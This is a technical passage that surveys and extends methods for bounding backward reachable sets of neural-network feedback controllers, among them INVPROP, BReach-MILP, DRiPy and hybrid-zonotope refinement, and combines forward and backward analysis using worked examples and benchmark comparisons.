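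I also can't tell from the methods alone which one does better. INVPROP applies the output constraint in every layer, but it keeps its input limits as a box, while DRIP uses polytopes, which can have slanted sides. DRIP may therefore start with better limits for the first layer when the set is slanted. I still expect INVPROP to do better over many steps, because DRIP uses each estimate as the next target and so carries its error forward. Over one or two steps, either could do better.

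### Starting from a forward reachable set

In backward problems, INVPROP's starting box is usually the whole valid input domain, and Kotha and colleagues describe the resulting limits on the neurons as almost vacuous. Nearly all the tightening therefore has to come from the sweeps.

A forward reachable set could give a smaller box. If the system starts in a known set, it can reach only certain states at each later time step, and any path to the obstacle must pass through them. Each copy of the network could then start with a box around the states reachable at its time step. The input bounds of some neurons would no longer straddle zero, and the triangles for the remaining neurons would be smaller before the first sweep.

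Suppose the running example starts between 0.6 and 3. Both copies of the ReLU are then always active, so the two-step network is 0.25x. The first calculation gives the exact answer, [0.6, 2], whereas starting from the box [−4, 4] took several sweeps to come close. But this interval is an outer bound only on the dangerous states within the starting set, so it leaves out the states from −0.5 to 0.6, which also lead to the obstacle.

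Forward boxes would also make it harder to reuse limits. The copy nearest the obstacle covers time 4 if the collision happens at time 5, and time 5 if it happens at time 6. These times have different forward boxes, so limits from the first problem might not hold in the second. One could use a single box that covers all the times, but it would be looser.

Kotha and colleagues did not test any of this, and there seems to be no published experiment that gives INVPROP a forward reachable set. The most similar method is CLIPPER, which *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces for forward verification. CLIPPER also joins copies of the loop into one graph, and it relaxes each step over the range of states that the initial set allows at that step. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a state or the two cases of a ReLU. It thus performs the forward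 half of the combination but does not compute backprojection sets.

### Later closed-loop uses

INVPROP is now easier to apply than it was in 2023. The documentation for auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, lists INVPROP as a supported method. The library also accepts networks with direct connections between distant layers. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on using the verifier for control, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the next state as the current state plus a network's output, with no extra neurons to carry the state.

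The tutorial's reachability example runs forward, from a box of current states to a box of next states. Its other control examples cover proving stability and planning a sequence of commands. Closed-loop work built on this verifier since INVPROP has mostly been of these kinds, and INVPROP's own two benchmarks, the double integrator and the quadrotor, remain the main evidence for it as a backward method. Both benchmarks have linear plants and small controllers.

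The encoding requires a linear plant, because a network's last layer can represent A x but not a nonlinear term such as v cos θ. For nonlinear plants, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm yet solves the backward problem directly.

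## Domain refinement when the plant is nonlinear

Most vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. For example, if a robot's controls are a speed v and a heading θ, its next position is (p₁ + v cos θ, p₂ + v sin θ), which no matrices A and B can reproduce. A method based on linear constraints then has to enclose the plant as well as the network, and both enclosures hold only over an assumed domain.

Shrinking that domain tightens the plant's enclosure. For example, the chord between the ends of the curve x² over an interval of width w lies up to w²/4 above the curve, so halving the interval quarters the gap. Halving a ReLU's limits also quarters the area of its triangle, so a smaller domain tightens the controller's approximation at the same time.

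### BReach-MILP and its assumed control limits

Rober and colleagues extended their backward analysis to nonlinear plants in a follow-up paper, with BReach-MILP. BReach-MILP uses OVERT, an algorithm that rewrites the dynamics as a combination of affine functions and nonlinear functions of one variable, such as sines and squares. OVERT then bounds each nonlinear function above and below by piecewise-linear functions. Products can be rewritten this way too, because xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

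Binary variables record which linear piece applies, so the linear programs become mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). BReach-MILP otherwise follows the same steps as BReach-LP, except that it encloses the dynamics twice. The first enclosure covers the whole operating region and all admissible controls, and BReach-MILP uses it to compute a box around the backreachable set. The second covers only this box, and BReach-MILP combines it with the network to bound the backprojection set.

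The second enclosure already shrinks the domain, but only once. The size of the new domain also depends on the control limits, as in BReach-LP.

The MILP can encode a ReLU network exactly, so the remaining error comes from the enclosure of the dynamics and from the boxes. But the domain still affects the controller's part of the problem. A MILP solver usually starts by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which turns each ReLU back into its triangle, and then splits the problem into cases. A smaller domain can shrink these triangles, so the solver starts from a tighter relaxation and may return a tighter bound if it runs out of time.

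Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on the robot with speed and heading controls, using a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. The bounds certified safety over nine steps from a starting box to the left of the obstacle. But unlike the bounds for the linear robot, they drifted to the right, so some states on that side might lead into the obstacle.

Simulations confirmed this. The training data gave headings between 0 and 2π, so the desired heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Both point right, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output has to pass through π in between, which points left into the obstacle. If the headings had ranged from −π to π, the error would have appeared on the left, and the backprojection sets would have reached the starting box.

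BReach-MILP is a concrete method. Rober and colleagues also tried a hybrid-symbolic version, which adds a symbolic step after every third concrete step and produced tighter sets. Later work calls this approach to nonlinear plants HyBReach-MILP.

### DRiPy: starting from the operating domain

DRiPy (Domain Refinement with Polyhedral Enclosures) extends DRIP's loop to nonlinear plants. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues introduced it in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, where it supplies the outer bounds for a strategy that also uses forward analysis. They write the plant as

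x⁺ = x + δ · (F(x) + π(x) + ε)

where δ is the length of a time step, F contains the nonlinear dynamics and ε is a disturbance from a known set. Since a state can have several successors, the bound must contain every state from which at least one successor lies in the target.

The algorithm starts with D equal to the operating domain, the region over which the user wants a guarantee. It then repeats four steps:

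1. Encode the controller over D as a MILP.
2. Enclose each component of F over D and encode the enclosures in the same way.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state coordinate, subject to x lying in D and x⁺ lying in the target.
4. Replace D with the resulting box.

The loop stops after a fixed number of passes, or earlier if the old volume divided by the new one, minus 1, falls below a threshold. The experiments used a limit of ten passes and a threshold of 0.01, so the loop could end early once a pass reduced the volume by less than about 1%. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* had set out the optimisation problems used in the third step.

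The polyhedral enclosures in the second step start from a set of points in the domain, with a lower and an upper value of the function at each. The algorithm joins the points into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. The enclosure over each simplex is the convex hull of the values at its corners.

A nonlinear version of the running example shows the loop at work. Add 0.1x² to the plant, so that x⁺ = x + 0.1x² − 0.5 ReLU(x), and keep the target [−0.5, 0.5]. The true backprojection set within the operating domain [−4, 4] is about [−0.528, 0.854]. Encode the ReLU exactly, and enclose x² between its chord and its tangents at the two ends of the domain:

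| Pass | Domain | Largest gap between chord and x² | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−4, 4] | 16 | [−2.1, 1.615] |
| 2 | [−2.1, 1.615] | 3.45 | [−0.882, 0.925] |
| 3 | [−0.882, 0.925] | 0.82 | [−0.579, 0.855] |
| 4 | [−0.579, 0.855] | 0.51 | [−0.535, 0.854] |

Refining the domain tightens only the plant's enclosure, because the controller's encoding is already exact. DRiPy's enclosures can use several pieces instead of a single chord, so they are tighter before any refinement.

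DRiPy includes the network from the first pass, so the domain determines the possible commands and no step requires control limits. In the example, the network's commands over [−4, 4] lie between −2 and 0. BReach-MILP needs control limits because it computes its first domain without the network, and the backreachable set could be unbounded if the control were unlimited.

The guarantee instead depends on the operating domain D, because the analysis does not cover states outside it. By the same nesting argument as for DRIP, no pass removes a state in D that can reach the target. BReach-MILP also assumes an operating region, so DRiPy makes one fewer assumption.

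The domain must also contain the initial states, but as printed, one of the published benchmarks does not meet this condition. The Unicycle car starts at a speed between 1.5 and 1.51, but its operating domain covers only speeds from −1 to 1. No set inside that domain could intersect the initial states, so the safety check would pass regardless of how the controller behaved. This may be a misprint, since the obstacle set covers speeds from −2 to 2.

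DRiPy's estimates are boxes, so refinement can stall while the bound is still loose, as it did for BReachLP-Iterate.

### Bounding several steps

Akinwande and colleagues describe three ways to look back more than one step:

- The **concrete** form runs the whole loop for one step, then uses the final box as the next target.
- The **symbolic** form encodes all the steps in one problem, so the number of binary variables grows with every step.
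- The **combined** form runs the concrete analysis first, then solves the symbolic problem with the concrete boxes as the domains for the corresponding steps.

The combined form works like ReBReach-LP's second pass, except that the smaller boxes tighten the enclosure of the dynamics as well as the encoding of the network.

Refining the symbolic form directly requires a separate domain for each state on the path, as in the combined form. The published two-step problem uses the same domain D for the first and second states, but the loop replaces D with a box that bounds only the first state. Suppose the plant moves every state left by 1 and the target is [0, 0.5]. The first pass correctly finds that the states two steps away are [2, 2.5]. If the next pass also applied this box to the second state, that state would have to lie in both [1, 1.5] and [2, 2.5]. The problem would have no solution,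 and the method would wrongly conclude that no state can reach the target.

### The three benchmark systems

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on three systems from the ARCH Competition, a competition for verification tools:

| System | State | Nonlinear terms | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, an actuated cart | 4 dimensions | 0.1 sin x₃ | 3 hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons |
| Unicycle, a simple car | Position, heading and speed | Speed times the sine and cosine of the heading | 1 hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons |
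| Attitude, a rigid aircraft | 3 orientation parameters and 3 rotation rates | Products of two or three state variables | 3 hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons |

For each system, they trained a small, a medium and a large network to imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising over the next few steps. The medium networks have as many neurons as the competition's controllers, the small ones half as many, and the large ones twice as many. Even the small networks are much larger than the double integrator's controller, which had ten neurons.

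### Volumes and times five steps back

The experiments computed an outer bound on the set of states five steps before the obstacle, using symbolic analysis. Each call to the solver could take up to 900 seconds. If a call ran out of time, the researchers used the best bound that the solver had proved so far, so the resulting set was looser but still valid. The table gives the volume of each set and the time needed to compute it:

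| System and controller | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.167 in 1.6 s | 0.042 in 5.2 s |
| TORA, medium | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 0.157 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
| TORA, large | 0.144 in 1.4 s | 0.166 in 2.5 s | 0.042 in 6.7 s |
| Unicycle, small | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 151 in 61 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
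| Unicycle, large | 1,820 in 4,740 s | 151 in 101 s | 42 in 1,611 s |
| Attitude, small | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |
| Attitude, medium | 373,000 in 1,903 s | 25,700 in 91 s | 125 in 1,060 s |
| Attitude, large | 373,000 in 2,257 s | 25,700 in 146 s | 125 in 627 s |

The last two columns use the same encoding, so comparing them isolates the effect of refinement. Refinement reduced the volume by a factor of about 4 on TORA, 3.7 on Unicycle and 200 on Attitude.

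Attitude probably gained most because its dynamics vary so much over the operating domain. Under the published formulas, the first orientation parameter changes by about 66 in one time step at the corner of the domain where all six variables are largest. At the centre of the obstacle, it changes by less than 0.03, and an enclosure over the whole domain has to cover both changes.

Volume ratios also grow with the number of dimensions. A 200-fold reduction in six dimensions shortens each side of the box by a factor of about 2.4 on average, and a fourfold reduction in four dimensions shortens it by a factor of about 1.4. The gap between Attitude and the other systems is therefore smaller in side length than in volume.

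The refined runs took two to three times as long as the unrefined ones on TORA and four to fifteen times as long on Attitude. On Unicycle, the factor was 31 for the small controller but only 2.3 for the medium one, where the loop needed far fewer passes. The time refinement takes seems to have no simple relation to network size.

The size of the network also has little effect on the bounds. On Attitude, all three controllers give the same volumes to three significant digits, so the plant's dynamics probably determine most of the bound's size.

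The refined Attitude box is still about eight times as wide as the obstacle, averaged over the six dimensions. Part of the extra width may belong to the true five-step set, which can be larger than the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues do not give the true volumes, so their experiment compares the methods without measuring how tight any of them is.

### How far the baseline comparison goes

DRiPy's refined sets are about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's on TORA, more than 40 times smaller on Unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller on Attitude. DRiPy was also faster on Unicycle and Attitude. On TORA, it took about five seconds, compared with one for HyBReach-MILP, and its sets were slightly looser than HyBReach-MILP's without refinement. HyBReach-MILP describes the dynamics more precisely, which helps when the problem is easy enough to solve in full.

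Refinement accounts for only part of these factors. On Unicycle, DRiPy's bounds were 11 to 12 times smaller than the baseline's before any refinement, so the different encoding contributed more than refinement did. On Attitude, the encoding contributed a factor of 14.5 and refinement contributed the remaining factor of 200.

Three features of the experiment also made the baseline's results worse:

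- **Timeouts.** HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time and returned unfinished bounds. A longer limit would have narrowed the gap in volume, though it would have widened the gap in time.
- **A coarser setting.** On Attitude, HyBReach-MILP timed out at the resolution that DRiPy used for the dynamics, so the researchers gave it a lower one.
- **Control limits.** The researchers chose HyBReach-MILP's control limits by a parameter search, and the paper does not report the values.

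On Attitude, the coarser setting may matter more than the timeouts. The baseline's total of 1,872 seconds for the small controller means that at most two calls could have used the full 900 seconds, while the final box has twelve sides. Yet the box fills 63% of the operating domain, so it excludes very little in any direction. The factor of 2,900 therefore compares DRiPy with a barely informative bound. It is good evidence that HyBReach-MILP does not scale to this system, but the 200-fold reduction is a better measure of the effect of refinement itself.

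### Refining a hybrid zonotope

DRiPy keeps only a box after each pass. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, use a box only to choose the next domain and keep a more detailed set as the estimate. They extend their exact method for linear plants, which represents backprojection sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope contains all points of the form

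c + Gξ + Hβ,  subject to Pξ + Qβ = b

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. Every choice of β gives a convex polytope or nothing, so the set can have holes or separate pieces, which a box would fill in.

The method uses two such sets. The first contains every pair (x, u) with u = π(x) and is exact for a ReLU network. The second encloses every triple (x, u, x⁺) that the nonlinear plant allows. Stacking the matrices of these two sets with those of the target set, which must contain x⁺, gives the backprojection bound without any optimisation.

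The refinement loop, called BReachNonlin-HZ, then works as follows:

1. Represent the network once, over the whole state set.
2. Compute the bounds for all time steps, using an enclosure of the plant over the full domain.
3. For each time step, find the range of each variable that enters a nonlinear term, given that the state lies in the current bound. This takes two MILPs per variable.
4. Enclose the plant again over these ranges, recompute all the bounds, and repeat.

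The new ranges affect only the enclosure of the plant. The target for each step is still the full hybrid zonotope from the previous step, so the boxes cause no wrapping effect. The loop leaves the representation of a ReLU network unchanged because it is already exact. A tanh network has to be enclosed, but the loop does not refine that enclosure, so the controller's error stays the same however many times the loop runs.

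Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator, a two-dimensional system whose only nonlinear term is −0.3x₁³, so each refinement needs just two MILPs per time step. The controller had hidden layers of ten and five neurons, and the target was a square with sides of 0.1. In the 2024 conference version, Zhang and colleagues report that refinement greatly tightened the five-step bound and that the error settled after one round.

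Computation time grows almost linearly with the number of refinement rounds, because the refined sets need no more variables or constraints than the originals. By contrast, each pass of DRIP can add facets to its polytope. The representation does grow with the number of time steps. In this example, each step adds 15 binary variables for the neurons and nine for the pieces of the cubic curve, so the five-step set has 120 binary variables.

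The binary variables make a hybrid zonotope harder to use than a box. If the initial set is a box, checking whether another box touches it requires only comparing intervals. Checking a hybrid zonotope requires solving another MILP, which may take much longer as the binary variables accumulate. Zhang and colleagues tested only the two-dimensional oscillator, so their results do not show whether the method would be practical on a system like Attitude.

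## Forward reachable sets as the controller's input domain

Forward reachable sets could shrink INVPROP's starting box, and they can do the same for the simpler backward steps of BReach-LP. A safety proof for a particular initial set has to consider only the states reachable from that set, so an outer bound on those states can replace the backreachable set as the relaxation domain.

Forward sets also take relatively little computation. In their 2021 paper, Everett and colleagues bounded them with linear programs, then found a closed-form solution that gives the same bounds about ten times faster. They applied the method to a system with 270 state variables, while the largest backward experiments described so far had six.

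### Stepping back inside the forward sets

Let I be the initial set and F(t) an outer bound on the states that the system can occupy at time t, with F(0) = I. At each time step up to some horizon τ, the forward analysis relaxes the controller over F(t) and bounds the next state to get F(t+1). The relaxation gives affine control bounds, with coefficients Φₜ, βₜ, Ψₜ and αₜ, that hold everywhere in F(t).

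If no F(t) touches the obstacle T, the forward analysis has already proved safety. Otherwise, for each time h at which F(h) touches the obstacle, we check whether a collision at that time is really possible:

1. **Start from the overlap.** Let S(h) = F(h) ∩ T.
2. **Step back.** For t = h − 1, h − 2 and so on down to 0, let S(t) be a box around all states x for which some control u satisfies
   - x ∈ F(t)
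   - Φₜx + βₜ ≤ u ≤ Ψₜx + αₜ
   - A x + B u + c ∈ S(t+1)
3. **Stop if a set is empty.** If no state satisfies the constraints at some t, the system cannot be in the obstacle at time h.

Each backward step solves the same linear programs as BReach-LP, but with F(t) in place of the box around the backreachable set. The control limits are no longer needed because the forward analysis already bounds the network's commands.

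If a forward set is large, we can intersect it with the backreachable set, or with any other valid outer bound, and relax the controller over the intersection. DRIP's loop can then shrink the domain further.

### Why the sets contain every collision

If a trajectory x(0), x(1), …, x(h) starts in I and is in the obstacle at time h, then x(t) lies in S(t) at every time t from 0 to h. We show this by induction, going backward from h.

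The state x(h) lies in F(h) because F(h) contains every state reachable at time h. This state also lies in T, so it lies in S(h).

Now suppose that x(t+1) lies in S(t+1). Since x(t) lies in F(t), where the affine bounds hold, the network's command u = π(x(t)) satisfies them. This command moves the system to x(t+1), which is in S(t+1). So x(t) meets all three constraints and therefore lies in S(t).

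If some S(t) is empty, no such trajectory exists. S(0) contains every initial state that could lead to a collision at time h, but a non-empty S(0) does not prove that a collision occurs.

The forward sets can come from a different method than the backward steps, or from several methods. The proof requires only that each F(t) contains all the states reachable at time t and that the control bounds hold over F(t).

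### The running example with an initial set

In the running example, the system halves a positive state at each step. If it starts between 2.6 and 4, its state is between 1.3 and 2 at time 1 and between 0.65 and 1 at time 2, so it is outside the obstacle [−0.5, 0.5] at both times.

Suppose a crude forward method returns the looser bounds F(1) = [1.1, 2.2] and F(2) = [0.4, 1.3]. F(2) overlaps the obstacle between 0.4 and 0.5, so forward analysis with these bounds cannot prove safety.

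We therefore set h = 2 and S(2) = [0.4, 0.5]. The ReLU is active everywhere in F(1), so its relaxation is exact and the next state is 0.5x. Only states between 0.8 and 1 move into S(2), but every state in F(1) is at least 1.1. S(1) is therefore empty, so one backward step rules out the collision.

BReach-LP could not have done this, because its two-step box ends at 3.15 and overlaps the initial set.

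With a looser bound at time 1, F(1) = [0.9, 2.4], the first backward step leaves S(1) = [0.9, 1]. The system would have to start between 1.8 and 2 to reach that interval at time 1. The initial set begins at 2.6, so S(0) is empty and the proof takes two backward steps instead of one.

Even a forward method that ignores the link between the state and the command is precise enough here. The network's commands range from −2 to −1.3 over [2.6, 4]. Combining every state with every command gives F(1) = [0.6, 2.7], and repeating the step gives F(2) = [−0.75, 2.4], which covers the entire obstacle. The backward steps still give S(1) = [0.6, 1] and an empty S(0).

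### What the backward steps add to the forward ones

In these examples, the backward steps relax the controller more precisely than the forward method does. With CROWN, the forward method would have found the exact sets and proved safety by itself.

In one dimension, stepping back with the same relaxation as the forward analysis never produces an empty set from a non-empty one. The forward analysis computes F(t+1) as the exact range of next states that the relaxation allows from F(t), so every state in F(t+1) has at least one predecessor in F(t) under that relaxation. A non-empty overlap with the obstacle therefore leads back to a non-empty S(0).

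In more dimensions, the forward boxes also contain states that even the relaxed system cannot reach, and the backward steps can exclude those states. In the double integrator with the control fixed at zero, for example, the position p increases by the velocity v at each step. If both start between 0 and 1, then after one step p is between 0 and 2 and v is still between 0 and 1, so F(1) is the box [0, 2] × [0, 1].

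An obstacle at positions from 1.5 to 2 and velocities from 0 to 0.25 would lie in the corner of F(1) where the position is high and the velocity low. But a system with a velocity of at most 0.25 must start at a position of at least 1.25 to get there, and no initial position exceeds 1. The first backward step therefore yields an empty set, even though it involves no network or relaxation.

The forward box did not capture the fact that only fast-moving systems get far. A forward method could keep this information by also bounding p − v, but someone would have to choose that direction in advance, whereas the backward step gets the direction from the obstacle.

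For the ground robot that could pass its obstacle on either side, the forward boxes cover the whole obstacle, so S(h) is the whole obstacle at those times. The forward sets therefore rule out little near the obstacle, and a proof depends mostly on how well the controller steers away from it, as in ordinary backward analysis.

### A second forward pass

If S(0) is not empty, we can run the forward analysis again from S(0) instead of I. At each time, we intersect the new forward set with S(t):

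F′(0) = S(0),  F′(t+1) = (bound on the next state from F′(t)) ∩ S(t+1)

Every trajectory that collides at time h starts in S(0) and stays in the sets S(t), so it also stays in the sets F′(t). If any F′(t) is empty, a collision at time h is impossible. Otherwise, we can step backward again inside the sets F′(t), and keep alternating forward and backward steps until a set is empty or the sets stop shrinking.

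The new pass can tighten the bounds even with the same relaxation method, because it relaxes the controller over smaller sets. For example, suppose a loop has two state variables, x and y. The controller sets the next x to |x|, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and y records the previous x. The system starts with x between −1 and 1 and y = 1. The obstacle contains states with x between 0.8 and 1 and y between −0.2 and 0.2.

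At time 1, x always equals |y|, so the system cannot be in the obstacle. But the two chords over [−1, 1] add up to 1 everywhere, so the relaxed controller can set the next x to 1 from any state. The analysis proceeds as follows:

- **First forward pass.** F(1) contains all states with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, so it touches the obstacle.
- **Backward step.** Since y at time 1 is the initial x, a collision requires an initial x between −0.2 and 0.2. The relaxation over [−1, 1] rules out none of these states.
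- **Second forward pass.** Over [−0.2, 0.2], the chords add up to only 0.2, so x is at most 0.2 at time 1. The obstacle starts at 0.8, so the collision is impossible.

The sets F′(t) now contain only the reachable states on trajectories that might collide at time h, so we cannot reuse them to check for a collision at another time.

When the collision is real, the sets cannot become empty, but S(0) contains every starting state that could lead to it. Suppose the running example starts between 1.8 and 4, with forward bounds F(1) = [0.8, 2.4] and F(2) = [0.3, 1.3]. Stepping back gives S(1) = [0.8, 1] and S(0) = [1.8, 2]. This proves that all starting states above 2 avoid the obstacle at time 2, and leaves less than a tenth of the initial set to examine. A simulation from 1.9 passes through 0.95 and reaches 0.475, which confirms the collision.

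### How many backward steps it takes

Ordinary backprojection sets do not depend on when the collision happens. The states three steps from the obstacle are the same whether the collision happens at time 3 or time 30. One sequence of τ backward steps therefore covers every collision time up to τ.

With forward sets as domains, this is no longer true. As with INVPROP's limits, the domain for a given step back depends on when the collision happens, so each collision time h needs its own sequence of up to h steps. This gives a total of at most

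1 + 2 + … + τ = τ(τ + 1)/2

A horizon of 20 steps then requires 210 backward steps instead of 20. With six state dimensions and two linear programs per dimension at each step, that is up to 2,520 programs instead of 240.

In practice, the number of steps is often much smaller, because only the times at which F(h) touches the obstacle need checking. If those are times 9 to 12, the total is at most 42. Each sequence also ends as soon as a set is empty.

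The number of CROWN runs does not have to grow either, because all the sequences can use the same τ relaxations, one for each F(t). A forward analysis based on CROWN has already computed these relaxations. Refining the domains separately for each collision time would require new runs.

The extra computation also disappears if the obstacle moves on a known schedule. Everett and colleagues allow a different avoid set at each time. With different sets, an ordinary backward analysis would also need a separate sequence for each collision time, starting from that time's avoid set.

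### Sharing work between collision times

We can return to τ steps by using one domain for all times, such as a box G around the union of all the forward sets. The system stays in G until the horizon, so a single relaxation over G is valid at every step. In the running example with the first set of forward bounds, G = [0.4, 4]. Starting from [0.4, 0.5], the backward steps give [0.8, 1] and then [1.6, 2], which does not intersect the initial set.

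This proof takes two steps, whereas the separate domains needed one. The interval [0.8, 1] remains after the first step because it lies in F(2). But a system there at time 2 could enter the obstacle only at time 3, beyond the horizon. We can avoid the extra step by leaving out forward sets that come too late. A state k steps before a collision must occur at time τ − k or earlier, so the domain for that step only needs to cover F(0) to F(τ − k). For the first step in the example, this gives [1.1, 4], and the backward set is empty again.

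A box around the union works well if the system stays in a small region, but many systems do not. The ground robot travels from one side of its obstacle to the other, so a box around all its positions includes most of the space in between. Keeping the forward sets as separate cells would give tighter relaxations, but each backward step would then process every cell, which makes the computation quadratic again.

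Another option is to keep a separate domain for each time but merge the collision times. The recursion starts with C(τ) = F(τ) ∩ T. At each earlier time t, C(t) is a box around two groups of states in F(t): those already in the obstacle and those that can move into C(t+1). C(0) then contains every initial state that leads to a collision at any time up to τ, and the computation takes only τ backward steps. But a box around both groups may also contain safe states between them.

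If we only need to know whether a collision is possible, we can instead solve one linear program for each collision time h. Each program checks for a path x₀, x₁, …, xₕ that satisfies the control bounds, keeps every xₜ in F(t), and ends in the obstacle. These are ReBReach-LP's path constraints with forward sets as the domains. With the same relaxations, this test rules out a collision whenever the separate backward steps do, because every state on such a path would also lie in the corresponding S(t). It can also rule out a collision when they cannot, since it does not enclose intermediate sets in boxes. But the programs grow with h, and a yes-or-no answer does not provide a smaller set for starting a second forward pass.

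### What the guarantee depends on

The resulting certificate covers only the initial set, horizon and disturbances that the forward analysis assumed.

The running example shows why the horizon matters. The system is safe at times 1 and 2, but at time 3 every trajectory from [2.6, 4] is between 0.325 and 0.5, inside the obstacle. The proof for two steps is correct, but it doesn't cover the collision at time 3.

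The same proof assumes that nothing disturbs the system. If a disturbance lowered the state by 0.12 at each step, a system starting at 2.6 would move to 1.18 and then to 0.47, which is in the obstacle. Both the forward and backward analyses must allow for such disturbances. Everett and colleagues model two kinds, each within a known range. Process noise changes the next state, and measurement noise changes what the controller observes. In each backward step, process noise becomes another variable in the linear programs. Measurement noise also changes the relaxation domain, which must contain every possible measurement, not just every state in F(t).

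A loose forward set is still valid, but it may not help. Suppose we keep F(2) = [0.4, 1.3] in the running example but loosen F(1) to [−2.5, 2.5], which is as wide as the backreachable set. The ReLU now needs the triangle relaxation, and the first backward step leaves [0.4, 1.5]. The next step leaves [2.6, 3] of the initial set, so the proof fails.

Forward sets tend to be loose when the initial set is large, because the controller's relaxation must cover a wide range of states from the first step. Everett and colleagues address this by partitioning the initial set. We would compute forward sets for each cell, then compute backprojections only for the cells whose forward sets intersect the obstacle. Forward boxes also accumulate error through the wrapping effect, so they may become too loose to help at later times.

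**Unsound forward sets.** If a forward set leaves out even one reachable state, the proof is invalid. Suppose the running example starts between 1.8 and 4, and someone estimates F(1) from simulations that start at 2.2, 3 and 4. The estimate is [1.1, 2], which contains no state that can enter the obstacle in one step. The backward step therefore returns an empty set, although the system collides if it starts at 1.9. Samples can guide partitioning because they affect only where the cuts go, but forward sets determine which states the analysis considers, so they need a proven bound.

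### Checking any starting state against one backward set

Restricting the analysis to one initial set also gives up an advantage of ordinary backprojection sets. These depend only on the obstacle and the closed loop, so once we have outer bounds for the steps up to τ, we can check any starting state by testing whether it lies in one of them. A robot could keep testing its current state this way without another reachability computation.

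In the running example, the two-step set [−0.5, 2] shows that a system at 2.5 will not be in the obstacle two steps later. The forward-restricted analysis gives no information about this state, because the initial set starts at 2.6. If the initial set changed, we would have to recompute the forward sets and every backward step that used them.

Ordinary backward bounds can also support stronger conclusions. For example, DRIP is used to prove that the ground robot is safe for all time by showing that the one-step backward bound fits inside the obstacle. A backward set restricted to F(t) would not support the same conclusion, since it might fit inside the obstacle only because F(t) excludes the other dangerous states.

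Forward sets are most useful for a fixed test, such as a landing approach that always begins in a known region. A single unrestricted backprojection set may be worth the extra effort for monitoring a robot in operation or checking many starting regions against the same obstacle.

### Wang and colleagues' combination for linear plants

Wang, Chen and colleagues combined forward and backward analysis for neural feedback loops in *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, published at the 2025 conference on Software Quality, Reliability and Security. According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, they used both analyses to refine domains in linear systems.

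That matches the purpose of the scheme above, but the details may differ. The description does not specify whether Wang and colleagues use a separate domain for each time, how they handle different collision times, whether they repeat the forward pass, or by how much the combination tightened the bounds.

*ZonoReach*, by El-Hajj, van Beers and Solanki (2025), also uses forward sets to limit a backward computation, but for choosing a robot's commands rather than verifying an existing controller.

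### Origins in program analysis

The general idea is much older than neural network verification. It comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that replaces sets too complex to compute exactly with simpler sets that contain them. Cousot and Cousot (1999), in *Refining Model Checking by Abstract Interpretation*, consider the states that can be reached from a program's initial states and can also reach its final states. If the final states are errors, these are the states an execution can pass through on its way to an error. They trace this approach to Cousot's work in 1978 and their joint work in 1992.

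Cousot and Cousot point out that combining the two analyses can be more precise than running them separately and intersecting the results. The running example shows the difference. At each time, we can intersect BReach-LP's box with the first set of forward bounds:

| Time | Forward set | BReach-LP's backward set | Intersection | Combined analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2.6, 4] | [−0.5, 3.15] | [2.6, 3.15] | Empty |
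| 1 | [1.1, 2.2] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [1.1, 1.5] | Empty |
| 2 | [0.4, 1.3] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.4, 0.5] |

All three intersections are non-empty, so they do not prove safety. BReach-LP relaxes the controller over the backreachable set, and intersecting the results afterward cannot remove the error this introduces. The combined analysis uses the forward set before relaxing the controller.

They also propose using an approximate analysis to reduce the number of states that an exact method must search, which can sometimes make an infinite search finite. For a neural feedback loop, one could similarly compute S(0) with linear programs and then pass only that set to a slower mixed-integer solver.

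Programs can run for an unlimited number of steps, so abstract interpretation usually computes a single set that contains the program's states at every step. The box G around the union of the forward sets does the same for a fixed horizon. If a forward analysis could find a set that the system never leaves, backward steps inside that set would be valid for any horizon.

### Why the gain comes only from approximation

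If we could compute either the forward or the backward sets exactly, we could determine whether the system is safe without combining the two directions. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proved that a system is safe over a given horizon under all disturbances if and only if the forward sets do not intersect the obstacle, or equivalently, the backward sets do not intersect the initial states.

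Mitchell also distinguishes a reach *set*, which contains the states at one time, from a reach *tube*, which contains the states at all times up to that one. For exact sets and worst-case disturbances, either can prove safety. With approximations, the choice matters because G, which bounds a reach tube, gives a looser relaxation domain than F(t), which bounds a reach set.

Errors also grow differently in the two directions. Mitchell found that backward computations are more likely to be numerically unstable, especially in systems that contract, meaning that nearby trajectories move closer together. Forward analysis works best on these systems. In the running example, each step halves the distance between positive states, so each backward step doubles it. An error of 0.01 at the edge of the obstacle would grow to about 10 after ten backward steps, while ten forward steps would shrink it to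 about 0.00001. Many controllers are designed to contract trajectories in this way, for example by steering a vehicle back to a planned path. Because S(t) always lies inside F(t), the backward error cannot grow beyond the forward bound.

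## Splitting the time horizon between forward and backward analysis

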